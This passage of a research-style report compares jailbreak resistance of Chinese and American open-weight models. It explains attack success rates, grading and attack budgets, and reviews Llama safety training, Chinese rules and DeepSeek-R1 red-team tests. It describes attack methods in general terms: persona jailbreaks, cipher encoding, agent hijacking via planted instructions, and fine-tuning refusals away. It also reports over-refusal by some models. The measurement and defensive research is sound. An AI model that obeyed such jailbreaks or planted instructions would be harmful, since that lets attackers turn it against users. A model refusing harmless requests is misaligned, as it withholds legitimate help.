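# Safety guardrails of Chinese and American open-weight AI models compared

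## What guardrails are and how their strength is measured

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI publish leading language models this way. American companies keep most of their best models closed, which means customers can use them only through a service the company controls. OpenAI, Google and Meta have also released open-weight models. Both open-weight and closed models have guardrails, which are anything that stops a model from helping with harmful requests, such as writing malware or assisting with fraud. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, security companies, academic researchers and government bodies began to test whether Chinese open-weight models refuse such requests as reliably as American models do.

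Most of these tests produce a percentage that is easy to misread. Its meaning depends on which guardrails were active, what kind of attack the testers used, how many tries they allowed and how they graded the answers.

### The layers of protection

The earliest way to guard against harmful requests is to filter the training data. A model trained on little text about making pathogens more dangerous may never learn enough to help. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, includes such filtering in its taxonomy of attacks and defences, but notes that the filtered model may generalise less well and be worse at recognising harmful material.

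After a model has learned from text, developers post-train it on example answers written by people and on people's comparisons between answers, which shape how it responds. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities.

The other layers surround the model. A system prompt gives the model instructions before the user's message and can put certain subjects off limits. A service filter is software that the model's host runs to check requests or answers and block some of them. It often uses a guard model, a separate and usually smaller model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Hosts can also log what users do and ban those who abuse the service. None of these layers is fully reliable. NIST warns that attackers can also target the detection systems, and that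 these may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) favours combining filters with refusal training because a jailbroken model can disguise its answer so that an output filter misses it.

The effects of data filtering and refusal training are in the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets them too. The developer can at most recommend a system prompt, which the new operator can delete. The service filter stays on the developer's servers. A guard model is available only if somebody has published one, and it protects nothing until the operator runs it.

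After release, a developer also cannot monitor how a model is used or withdraw it, and a fix reaches only those who adopt it, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Users can also undo the refusal training by altering the weights. Developers' documentation gives outsiders little help in judging these problems. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed this documentation and found that developers reported little about most kinds of technical safeguard and generally nothing about resistance to tampering.

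### Kinds of attack

The simplest test is a direct request for something harmful, which shows whether the model has any working guardrail. A jailbreak words or stages the request so that the model answers what it would otherwise refuse. According to NIST, hand-written jailbreaks work in two main ways. Some set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Others put the request into a form that the model can interpret but that its safety training seldom covered. A multi-turn attack spreads the request over a conversation that starts innocently and moves toward its goal in steps. Testers can automate much of this by having a second AI model write and revise the attempts.

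In agent hijacking, the user is the victim. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser, and an attacker hijacks it by planting instructions in a page or file that it will read. Agents are vulnerable because they generally receive trusted instructions and untrusted data in one combined input, according to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST body that tests AI models. The planted instruction may look as harmless as "send this email", so a model that reliably refuses questions about bombs can still be easy to hijack.

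An attacker can alter a model's weights until it no longer refuses, without needing cleverly worded prompts. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the access needed to do this. Customers of a closed model have only restricted access, and only if the company offers to customise the model on their data.

Strength against one attack is weak evidence of strength against another. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 121 models through 46 safety, security and privacy tests in *aiXamine*. In the jailbreak tests, models scored an average of 47 points out of 100 higher in their best category than in their worst. Whether a model is said to "resist jailbreaks" therefore depends mostly on which jailbreaks the tester chose.

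### Attack success rate and the grading of answers

The usual measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

Here N is the number of harmful test requests. Each request has its own c, which is 1 if the grader decides that the attack obtained a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If 40 of 400 requests get harmful answers, the rate is 10%. A lower rate means stronger guardrails.

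A model that refused everything would score zero, the best possible score, so careful testers also count over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests. Among the models that Deniz and colleagues tested, those that were more resistant to jailbreaks tended to be less willing to answer harmless questions (r = −0.39). Claude 3.5, from the American company Anthropic, scored 99.3 out of 100 for safety alignment but refused about a third of the harmless requests.

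The only difficult part of the formula is determining c. The crudest grader searches the answer for stock refusal phrases and records a success if it finds none. For *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) hired five people to rate 1,361 answers to harmful requests, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching gave scores that were on average 0.48 higher than the human ratings.

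A model can respond to a harmful request without refusing and still give no useful help. One earlier paper reported that translating requests into a little-used language had a 43% success rate as an attack on OpenAI's GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They therefore use a language model to grade each answer on whether it contains a refusal, how specific it is and how convincing it is.

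score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The grader records whether the model refused (1 or 0) and rates how convincing and how detailed the answer is, each from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero whatever else it contains. Otherwise, the score is the average of the two ratings, so a fully convincing answer (1) with middling detail (0.5) scores 0.75. The grader's scores were on average 0.01 higher than human ratings. The average gap in either direction was 0.08, compared with 0.58 for phrase-matching.

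Two further experiments suggest that many jailbroken answers are useless because the jailbreak itself makes the model's answers worse. In the first, the researchers applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained its refusals away. Dolphin already answered harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any fall in its scores had to come from worse answers. In the second, they wrapped harmless exam questions in the same jailbreaks and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at defeating refusals tended to lower answer quality the most, though a few defeated refusals and still produced detailed, harmful answers.

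StrongREJECT, the benchmark that came out of this work, pairs the grader with 313 harmful requests in six categories, including violence, disinformation and illegal goods. It contains only requests that leading models of the time refused and that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour. This makes the set safe to publish. A high score is therefore evidence that a model fails to refuse harmful requests, but only weak evidence that it holds knowledge an attacker could not find elsewhere.

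HarmBench is larger and measures something slightly different. It has 510 harmful behaviours, of which 400 are text and 110 involve an image. Half of the text behaviours are plain requests, a quarter come with supporting material that makes them more specific, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text, which most readers would not think of as harmful content. Apart from the copyright cases, Mazeika and colleagues count an attempt as a success if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the computer code it wrote would not run. They chose this rule to separate guardrails from ability. A weak model with no guardrails could therefore score near 100% on HarmBench and low on StrongREJECT. HarmBench is better for judging whether a developer taught its model to refuse, while StrongREJECT comes closer to measuring what an attacker would gain.

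The same researchers used this instrument to test 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. No attack worked on every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one. Within a family, model size made no difference to robustness, but robustness varied greatly between families. The researchers concluded that training data and methods matter far more than scale, which makes it reasonable to ask how a particular developer trained its models.

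Better graders still make mistakes. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) used StrongREJECT to grade an altered DeepSeek model, which scored over 93% for harmfulness and refused only 1.7% of requests. When they read the answers, they found that the alteration had eliminated the model's reasoning and badly degraded its writing. In another case, an automated attack had softened a request until it was barely harmful, but the grader still gave the answer a high score.

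Errors of this kind matter most when they fall unevenly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation:

measured rate = (harmful answers caught × true rate) + (harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

The first and third terms are the grader's hit rate and false-alarm rate. In their example, two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the grader is right on 80% of the answers from each. If the grader catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, but the figures for the second model are 76% and 16%, the first model appears to fail 60% of the time and the second 46%, a gap of 14 points between two equally safe models. This problem occurs in practice. An earlier team noticed that their graders often marked one safe behavior of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful but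 rarely made this mistake with other models. The remedy is to report the grader's hit and false-alarm rates separately for each model, which jailbreak studies rarely do.

A poor list of requests can also make a measurement unreliable. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten "political activities" requests in one large study and judged that complying would clearly break the developer's policy for only one of them.

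### Repeated attempts

Attackers can try more than once. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 10%, the chance that 30 tries all fail is 0.9^30, or about 4%. The attacker's chance of success against the same model therefore rises from 10% with one try to about 96% with 30.

| Success per try | After 1 try | After 10 tries | After 30 tries |
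|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 96% |

Attack success rates depend on how many attempts testers allow, so a rate reported without this attack budget is incomplete, and rates from tests with different budgets cannot be compared. A model that fails on 2% of attempts will show a 45% success rate if testers allow 30 attempts, while a model five times as easy to break will show only 10% if they allow one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), for instance, states that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when given 10 attempts, which would take a success rate of only 7% per attempt.

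Researchers have also compared attacks that were given different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a paper in which one attack on Meta's Llama 2 had succeeded 89% of the time and a rival attack 31%. The first attack had kept the best of 392 answers to each request, while the second had been allowed only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to a Llama 2 model without a jailbreak. They sent each request 50 times, with the randomness of the model's answers turned up, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different grader.

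Real tests do not follow the formula exactly, because some requests are much harder to get through than others. When CAISI repeated five hijacking tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each try, success within 25 tries would have been almost certain. Four tasks that always succeed eventually and one that never does would give exactly 80%. Evaluators therefore have to run repeated tries to measure what a persistent attacker would achieve, because they cannot calculate it from a published single-try average.

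Measured strength also depends on the attacker's skill. In the same work, the strongest previously known attack hijacked an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time, while attacks that British and American government testers designed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. A later contest drew more than 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks succeeded at least once against every model, though far more often against some than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones, but not vice versa. A fixed set of attacks collected from weak models will therefore make a strong model look more secure than it is.

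### Country and openness

A Chinese open-weight model and an American closed service differ in both country and openness, so either difference could explain a gap between their test scores.

The way testers access models also affects the scores. Deniz and colleagues tested closed models through their developers' services, with content filters left on, and ran open-weight models on their own machines. A closed model's score therefore includes the effect of the service filter, while an open model's score reflects the weights alone. This comparison fairly represents what users encounter, but it is lopsided as a measure of refusal training. The study also lists DeepSeek-R1 as proprietary, although anyone can download it.

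In their table, which country appears to lead in jailbreak resistance depends on which models are compared. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-27B scored 99.5 and OpenAI's closed GPT-4o scored 51.4, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.8 and Anthropic's closed Claude 4.5 scored 98.5. The higher scorer in each pair is also the newer model, so these comparisons don't separate country from age. A test of the effect of country has to compare open-weight models of about the same date, under the same hosting and attack budget. Measuring the effect of the service filter requires running the same weights with and without it.

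## Before 2025: Llama's safety training, Chinese rules and early comparisons

Before DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight models with the best-documented refusal training were Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, and Llama 3, from 2024. Stronger models have since replaced both, but Meta's papers on them still show how a developer trains a model to refuse requests before releasing its weights. In the same years, the Chinese government began to regulate what AI models could say to the public, but its rules applied to companies running AI services.

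### How Meta trained Llama 2 to refuse

Meta began safety training with supervised examples. According to its paper *Llama 2* (2023), trained annotators wrote requests they thought might draw an unsafe answer, then wrote the answer the model should give. Their instructions covered crime, hateful or harmful behaviour, and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice, along with attack styles such as role play and false premises. The model soon wrote safe answers that were often more detailed than the annotators' own. After a few thousand examples, Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers instead of writing them.

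For each risky request, an annotator picked the safer of two answers. Meta used these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. Detailed instructions for making a bomb are helpful but unsafe, and a single score would have to balance the two, so Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Each learned by minimising this quantity:

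loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

The two r terms are the scores the reward model gives the preferred and the rejected answer, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin m is larger when the annotator found the preferred answer much better, which trains the model to put a wider gap between the two scores. With m at zero, the loss is about 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher and 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so training pushes the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones.

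Llama 2 then generated several answers to each request, and Meta trained it further on the answer with the highest reward. In later rounds, Meta added a second reinforcement-learning method.

Another step trained the effect of a system prompt into the model's weights, so an operator couldn't remove it just by deleting the prompt. Meta placed an instruction to be safe and responsible before risky requests, collected the more careful answers, and trained the model to give them without the instruction. The instruction sometimes made good answers vague, so Meta kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

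More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, then tried to get the model to produce unsafe answers, and Meta used their successful prompts in further training. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the number of successful prompts per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. On average, each new version responded safely to 90% of the prompts that had worked on the previous one. The testers sought unsafe answers only in English, though some of their prompts were in other languages.

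Meta also tested how the amount of safety training affected helpfulness and over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. It trained six versions of the model on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples but varied the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000. Safety scores rose with the amount of safety data while average helpfulness stayed level, though Meta used its own reward models for the scoring. Over-refusal also rose. It stayed rare on ordinary requests, at about 0.05%, but was much more common on a set of 210 harmless requests chosen to look dangerous, such as one for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". Meta acknowledged that its safety tuning "goes too far" in some instances.

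### What changed with Llama 3

Meta trained Llama 3 to limit both how often it broke the safety policy and how often it refused harmless requests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the main addition, a set of borderline requests that resemble harmful ones but are paired with helpful answers. Meta adjusted the ratio of harmful to borderline examples until both error rates were acceptable. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion one to reach similar safety, and it was worse at telling the two kinds of request apart. Meta found that the quality of the examples mattered more than their number. It then reinforced the safety training with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

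Safety training in English did not readily carry over to other languages, so Meta had to collect examples for each one. Its testers also found that mixing languages in a conversation made it easier to get the model to produce violating responses. Meta reported results for Llama Guard, the guard model it released alongside Llama 3, in eight languages, not including Chinese.

In Meta's internal tests, the largest Llama 3 model broke the safety policy significantly less often than a rival open model, but refused more harmless requests. Meta withheld the rival's name because outsiders could not reproduce the tests, so the result does not show how Llama compared with any particular Chinese model. Refusal training also gave limited protection against planted instructions, which succeeded 21.7% of the time against the largest model. On average, Llama 3 was more vulnerable to these attacks than GPT-4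 Turbo and Google's Gemini Pro, but less so than the Mixtral models from the French company Mistral.

### What China required of public AI services

No law required Meta to do any of this, but in China the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. They ban content such as incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Providers must stop illegal output when they discover it, retrain the model to correct the problem and report it to the authorities. Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government.

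The details of that assessment came in February 2024 with TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). TC260 is China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, and the companies that helped to draft the document included Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu AI, now known as Z.AI. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
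| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers in medicine or critical infrastructure |

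Providers must build three banks of test questions and keep them up to date. The first should hold at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The provider tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of its answers must be free of the listed risks. The second holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering the first two groups in the table. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more.

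The third bank tests for over-refusal. It also holds at least 500 questions, on subjects including China's political system, history and culture as well as gender and health. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300, so a service that declined every question about Chinese politics would fail.

The 95% refusal rate is less strict than it sounds, because providers write their own questions and may carry out the assessment themselves, and TC260 does not require them to try jailbreaks. The list of 31 risks also omits malware and biological and chemical weapons, which are prominent in Western safety tests. In the general provisions, TC260 tells providers to pay attention to these dangers, but it sets no pass mark for them. A model could pass the Chinese assessment and still do badly on a test such as HarmBench.

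The duties apply to anyone who provides a service to the public in mainland China, whether through a chatbot or an interface for other companies' software. Neither document mentions releasing weights. The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the mainland public, which suggests that publishing weights alone creates no duty under them.

The rules can still affect the weights indirectly. TC260 applies the 90% requirement to the model's output before any further processing, so a provider can't meet it just by filtering answers. A company that builds a public service on somebody else's model must use one filed with the authorities, which gives developers a reason to file models they hope Chinese businesses will adopt. Other required safeguards are part of the service, not the model's weights. Providers must screen user input with keywords and classifiers,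 and suspend users who repeatedly enter banned material.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard based on this document, took effect on November 1, 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it, and DeepSeek was among the organisations that drafted it. The standard keeps the same 31 risks and pass rates. A new clause requires providers of models that run on a user's own device to supply a module that checks output against keywords and receives updates. This duty also applies to service providers, so it does not cover a third party running downloaded weights.

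### S-Eval: Chinese and American models on one test

The broadest early comparison came from Zhejiang University and Alibaba. In *S-EVAL*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested 21 open and closed models with 1,000 harmful requests in Chinese and the same 1,000 in English. They fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen models to write the requests, then discarded those that a panel of models nearly always answered safely. They also applied ten kinds of jailbreak to each request, producing 20,000 attack prompts. Another fine-tuned Qwen model graded the answers.

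The table gives the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer, first without a jailbreak and then averaged over the ten jailbreaks. All the models are open-weight except GPT-4-Turbo and Baidu's ErnieBot.

| Model (developer's country) | English, plain | English, jailbreaks | Chinese, plain | Chinese, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (US) | 30.9 | 16.9 | – | – |
| Llama-2-70B (US) | 22.8 | 21.8 | – | – |
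| Llama-3-70B (US) | 45.3 | 27.6 | – | – |
| Gemma-7B (US) | 38.2 | 43.8 | 50.4 | 52.2 |
| Mistral-7B (France) | 65.8 | 63.8 | – | – |
| Qwen-1.8B (China) | 52.4 | 52.6 | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen-72B (China) | 28.5 | 48.2 | 26.9 | 49.5 |
| Baichuan2-13B (China) | 22.6 | 52.4 | 33.4 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (US, closed) | 40.0 | 32.8 | 42.3 | 34.0 |
| ErnieBot-4.0 (China, closed) | 12.4 | 46.4 | 20.3 | 36.5 |

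In Yuan and colleagues' English tests, Llama-3-8B resisted jailbreaks best, ahead of GPT-4-Turbo, and Mistral-7B was the weakest model. The paper's text gives Llama-3-8B's attack success rate as 21.77%, but in its results that figure is listed for Llama-2-70B, and the ten scores for Llama-3-8B average 16.90%. No Llama or Mistral model was tested in Chinese, so these results apply only to English. Among the open-weight models tested in Chinese, the tiny Qwen-1.8B was the most robust, with an attack success rate of 46.4%, about three points lower than Qwen-72B's. Google's Gemma was the only American open-weight model in the Chinese test, and its rate of 52.2% fell within the range of the Chinese models.

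The Chinese model Qwen-72B looked safer than the American Llama-3-70B when requests were plain, but less safe when jailbreaks disguised them. Qwen gave harmful answers to 28.5% of plain requests in English, compared with 45.3% for Llama. Under jailbreaks, Qwen's rate rose to 48.2% and Llama's fell to 27.6%.

On average, the jailbreaks succeeded less often than plain requests against all three Llama models in the table. That average includes some very weak attacks. Encoding the request in a cipher worked only 5.5% of the time in English, compared with 73.8% for hiding it inside an innocent-looking task. An attacker would switch to a method that works. When Yuan and colleagues counted a success if any of the ten jailbreaks worked, the rate in English for Llama-3-8B was 76.1%, still lower than Qwen-72B's 99.6% but too high to offer much protection.

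Llama 3 also answered plain harmful requests more often than Llama 2. Meta's effort to reduce over-refusal may explain this, but S-Eval did not measure over-refusal, so it cannot confirm that.

Some models' safety varied widely by language. Baichuan2-13B answered 77.4% of plain requests safely in English but only 33.9% in Korean, and ChatGLM3-6B, a Zhipu model, fell from 59.7% in Chinese to 29.2% in French. An attack that staged a conversation between two characters succeeded against ErnieBot 2% of the time in Chinese and 97.2% of the time in English. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a safety guardrail that failed to detect the attack in English. Poor language skills can also make a model look safe. ChatGLM3-6B did well in Korean largely because its answers were often irrelevant or repetitive.

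Several authors worked for Alibaba, whose models they were testing, and a Qwen model acted as judge. Against human labels, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 92% in Chinese and 88% in English, but all the answers in that check came from a single Qwen model. Its error rates on Llama's answers could differ, which is the problem Chouldechova and colleagues describe. A second check is somewhat reassuring, because the judge's scores for 12 models in English correlated closely (0.92) with those from a Meta guard model. The judge also did not simply favour its own family, since Qwen scored worse than Llama under jailbreaks.

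Research from outside China also supported Llama's lead in English. In early 2024, Mazeika and colleagues found that the Llama 2 chat models were the most robust to many of their attacks. Just before DeepSeek-R1 was released, then, there was good reason to think that Llama was unusually hard to jailbreak in English, but little evidence that American open-weight models in general were safer than Chinese ones. On plain English requests, two Chinese models, Yi-34B and Qwen-72B, gave harmful answers 60.7% and 28.5% of the time, a gap about twice as large as the one between Qwen-72B and Llama-3-70B. A model's developer and the language of the request were better guides to its safety than its country of origin. None of the 21 models in S-Eval came from DeepSeek.

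## The first tests of DeepSeek-R1, January to June 2025

On January 31, 2025, three security companies announced that DeepSeek-R1 had failed their safety tests. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The best-known result came from the American technology company Cisco, whose researchers got R1 to comply with every harmful request they tried. Meta's Llama 3.1 did almost as badly in the same test, although earlier Llama models had been unusually hard to jailbreak. The second company, Enkrypt AI, compared R1 only with closed American models. The third, Qualys, tested a much smaller model derived from Llama, not R1 itself.

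### Cisco's 50 requests

The researchers came from Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that Cisco had bought in October 2024, and from the University of Pennsylvania. According to Cisco, they picked 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a benchmark by Mazeika and colleagues. For each request, an automated attack searched for a wording that would make the model comply. Software checked the answers for refusals, and people helped verify the jailbreaks. The whole assessment cost less than $50.

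The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero, so Cisco's attack could not succeed just by repeating the same request, as Chouldechova and colleagues had done with Llama 2. The attack could still try many different wordings, and Cisco did not disclose how many it allowed. A request counted as a success if the attack found any jailbreak for it. The 100% success rate therefore means that the attack eventually worked on all 50 requests, though individual attempts may have failed.

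HarmBench supplies the harmful requests, but Cisco's algorithm had to find the jailbreaks. Some news reports missed this distinction. In *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*, Dyos (2025) wrote in Fortune that the team had used 50 common jailbreak prompts.

Cisco ran the same attack on five American models. The table compares four of them with R1, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from Cisco's percentages by the exact binomial method. The fifth, Google's closed Gemini 1.5 Pro, had an attack success rate between those of Claude and Llama, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*.

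| Model | Weights | Successes out of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 48 | 96% | 86–99.5% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 43 | 86% | 73–94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 18 | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1-preview | Closed | 13 | 26% | 15–40% |

Fifty successes in 50 requests are compatible with R1 blocking up to 7% of such requests. If the attack's true success rate were 93%, the chance of that result would be 0.93^50, or about 2.7%, just above the usual 2.5% cut-off for one end of a 95% confidence interval.

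The intervals for R1 and Llama overlap, and chance could easily have produced the gap. Llama blocked two requests and R1 blocked none. If the models were equally weak, the same model would block both requests about half the time (a probability of 49/99). The test therefore gives almost no evidence that R1 was weaker than Llama.

GPT-4o blocked seven requests and R1 blocked none. If the two models were equally weak, all seven blocks would come from the same model only about 1.2% of the time, so the test suggests that R1 was weaker than GPT-4o, even though their intervals overlap slightly. The test does not show a clear difference between GPT-4o and Llama (p = 0.16). The gap between o1-preview and the two open-weight models is far too large to be due to chance, since the upper end of o1-preview's interval is less than half the lower end of Llama's.

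Critics complained that 50 requests were too few. They were too few to distinguish R1 from Llama, but enough to distinguish it from o1-preview. Cisco would have needed about 150 requests per model for the four-point gap between R1 and Llama to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In a 2026 study of other models, it used 2,006 single-turn prompts per model. A weaker attack might also have helped, because the weakest models are hard to rank when an attack succeeds almost every time.

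R1 and Llama were the only open-weight models in the test, so only they allow a like-for-like comparison between the countries, and the test showed no reliable difference between them. The American models differed widely from one another. Even OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview had rates 60 percentage points apart. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods may have compromised R1's safety, but the test did not isolate the effect of those methods.

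### The undisclosed attack

Cisco described its attack only in general terms, and a reader commenting on the post asked for the procedure so they could reproduce the results. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, a research paper that Cisco (2025) described as expanding on the R1 test, contains part of the procedure.

In the published method, one language model writes jailbreaks for another and improves them using feedback on how close each came to working. The feedback comes from the target's logits, its numerical scores for possible next words. Anyone running an open-weight model can read these scores, but a company offering a closed model can withhold them. The researchers therefore added a transfer attack, in which they developed jailbreaks without the target's logits and then made several attempts on the target.

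This approach succeeded against o1-preview 56% of the time and against DeepSeek-R1 100% of the time. The o1-preview figure is more than double the 26% in Cisco's first test and well outside that result's interval, so chance in the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the rise. The gap between the two models fell from 74 percentage points to 44 when the attack changed.

The paper only partly answers the complaint about secrecy. It describes the kind of attack the team used but not the settings or the number of attempts behind the January figures, so nobody can reproduce the 26% from it. The 56% shows that o1-preview's resistance to attack depended heavily on the method used.

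Cisco also used a lenient standard for success. It reported that R1 gave an "affirmative answer" to every request, but not how specific or accurate the answers were. Souly and colleagues had already found that many answers from jailbroken models are useless. Cisco's result is good evidence that R1 failed to refuse under attack, but weaker evidence that the answers would have helped an attacker.

### Enkrypt AI's ratios

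Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) covers five kinds of failure and compares R1 with three closed models: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The testers tried to obtain harmful content by putting their goal inside a story or using a prompt that changed automatically in response to the model's answers. They reported R1's failure rates as percentages and the other models' results mostly as ratios. Dividing R1's rate by each ratio gives the approximate rates in the last three columns.

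| Type of failure | R1 | o1 | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 45% | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| Insecure or malicious code | 78% | 17% | 31% | 62% |
| Chemical, biological and cybersecurity content | 13% | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| Toxic language | 6.7% | 2.7% | about 0% | 1.5% |
| Bias | 83% | similar to R1 | 28% | similar to R1 |

R1 did worst or tied for last in every category, but the margins varied widely. It was 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful content, 1.25 times as likely as GPT-4o to produce insecure code, and about as biased as both OpenAI models.

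Enkrypt AI put the factor of 11 in the headline of its press release. That figure depends on o1's very low failure rate. The company did not say how many tests it had run, so nobody can work out how much of the gap could be due to chance. If it had run 100, o1 would have failed about four. One more failure would have cut the ratio to nine, and one fewer would have raised it to 15.

The attacks were also much weaker than Cisco's. Enkrypt AI obtained harmful content from R1 45% of the time and from GPT-4o about 18% of the time, while Cisco succeeded 100% and 86% of the time. Both companies found R1 more vulnerable than GPT-4o, but they differed widely on the size of the gap. Enkrypt AI tested no other open-weight model, so its figures can't show whether R1 was worse than Llama. It also didn't say whether it had used the models through their developers' services, where filters might have helped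 the closed ones.

Enkrypt AI printed an example for each category, and several are milder than their labels suggest. The chemical example explains how mustard gas damages DNA, but not how to make the gas. The code example is a DOS-era technique with ordinary uses that keeps part of a program in memory after it ends. In the extremism example, R1 explains how terrorist groups recruit people and presents this as help in countering them. Enkrypt AI's press release, *DeepSeek R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (2025), described the same answer as a persuasive recruitment blog. It also stated that R1 was 4.5 times as likely as o1 to produce "functional hacking tools", but the full report describes no check of whether the code worked.

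These few examples suggest that some of the failures Enkrypt AI counted would not have helped an attacker much, though they can't show how the graders treated the rest. Enkrypt AI's broad definition of harm, which includes bias in a made-up hiring decision, suggests the same.

### Qualys and the distilled models

R1 has 671 billion parameters, too many for most people to run, so DeepSeek also released smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made them by distillation, training existing Llama and Qwen models to reproduce R1's way of solving problems. These distilled models carry the DeepSeek-R1 name, but their weights began as Meta's (Llama) or Alibaba's (Qwen).

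Qualys tested the version of DeepSeek-R1 based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Bachwani (2025), in *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI*, reported that it failed 58% of 885 jailbreak attempts, which used 18 types of attack. Most of these involved telling the model to adopt a persona without ethical limits, while others disguised the harmful words. The margin of error is about three percentage points either way if the attempts are independent.

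In a separate test, the model failed 61% of 891 questions in 16 categories, with another language model grading the answers. The categories included violence and illegal activities, but also factual errors, legal information and whether the model encourages people to rely on it too much, so the 61% is not an attack success rate in the usual sense. The model did worst in a category called "misalignment" and best on sexual content.

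Bachwani named the 8-billion-parameter version in the post but called the work an analysis of DeepSeek's "flagship reasoning model". The test used a far larger sample than Cisco's, but on a different model. Qualys included no model for comparison, and the obvious choice was the Llama model DeepSeek had started from. If the original Llama had failed 55% of the same attempts, most of the weakness would have come from Meta's model, whereas if it had failed 20%, DeepSeek's training would have been the likely cause.

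Tests of distilled models are still useful because many people use those models in place of R1, but the results should not be treated as measurements of R1 itself. IBM offered only distilled versions, according to Techzine's *DeepSeek is unsafe and it's got nothing to do with China*. Murphy and colleagues also used one, based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, in their February 2025 study of fine-tuning.

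### Distilled DeepSeek models against GPT

Academic researchers published more of their methods. In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) used HarmBench to compare five distilled DeepSeek models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with four 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They graded the answers with HarmBench's own classifier. They reached the GPT models through an OpenAI interface that they say added no moderation, so service filters should not have affected the results.

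The table gives attack success rates for direct requests and four kinds of jailbreak. The DeepSeek column shows the range across the five sizes.

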